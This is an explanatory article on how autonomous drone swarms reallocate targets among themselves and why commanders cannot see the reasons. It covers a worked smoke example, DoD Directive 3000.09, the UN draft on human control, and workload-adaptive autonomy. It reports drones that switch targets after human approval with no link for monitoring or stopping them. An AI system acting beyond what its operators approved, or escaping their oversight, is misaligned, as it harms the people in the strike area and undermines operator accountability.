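If A crashes, B goes to T1, C to T2 and D to T3. If A is working but smoke hides it from B, then B, C and D make the same moves while A is still on its way to T1. Two drones end up on T1 and none on T4, and the total falls to 37.

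The commander sees three drones move up and remembers that they do this when the first one is lost. She concludes that A has crashed, but the actual cause is something that B's camera missed. Knowing the rule makes her wrong conclusion more convincing. If she didn't know it, D's move would be especially puzzling, because D leaves the task it does best while C, the drone ahead of it, is in plain view.

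To explain why the agents switched tasks, a commander needs both the rule they followed and a message with the observation that triggered the switch, such as "B has lost sight of A".

A commander of the latest V2Us could not receive such a message. CSIS reports that drones recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, but that those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link. Nobody can monitor these drones as they switch targets, or stop them. The people who launch them can only try to predict their behaviour beforehand, which is difficult when the rule depends on what each camera sees.

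### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

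The directive requires an understandable interface but not an understandable decision, so an interface can meet these requirements without explaining a reallocation. For example, "B to T4, C to T2" is easy to understand and reports the drones' status correctly, but it leaves out why they moved.

A group of government experts at the United Nations has been drafting rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2025 draft, a negotiating text that does not bind any state, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

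Officials often describe human control as approving a strike. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, says in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that a human always authorises drone strikes. But if drones can trade targets after the approval, the strike may differ from the one the operator had in mind. The replacement drone may arrive ten minutes later, after people have walked into the area, or it may carry a larger warhead. The operator would need to know about the switch to judge whether her approval still holds, and even then automation bias might lead her to let it stand.

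Longo asks for more than either text. In his view, meaningful human control requires that people can understand and contest what a system does and answer for it, from its design to the review after a mission. He warns that without clear rules on accountability, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. He also warns that organisations turn principles into logs, checklists and prompts, which may show control only on paper. A button marked "accept reallocation", for example, would record that a person agreed, even if she had three seconds to decide and was given no reason for the change.

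Some projects are also working on systems that adjust their own autonomy to the operator's mental state. Longo mentions a mode that reallocates tasks when workload is high. The workload algorithm from OFFSET drove such a system in an earlier laboratory study, but not at Fort Campbell. In such a system, a task could move because the commander's heart rate had risen. The map would not show this cause, so the display would have to show that the system had estimated that she was overloaded. She should also be able to reject that estimate, since stress alone seems to have inflated the estimates on 16 November.

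No published field trial appears to have measured whether commanders understand why tasks move from one agent to another. Armed forces and manufacturers have reported the number of aircraft, the missions flown and what the software can do. The analysis by Adams and colleagues comes closest, because it records what a commander was trying to find out when workload was highest, but it doesn't report whether the commander found the right answer.
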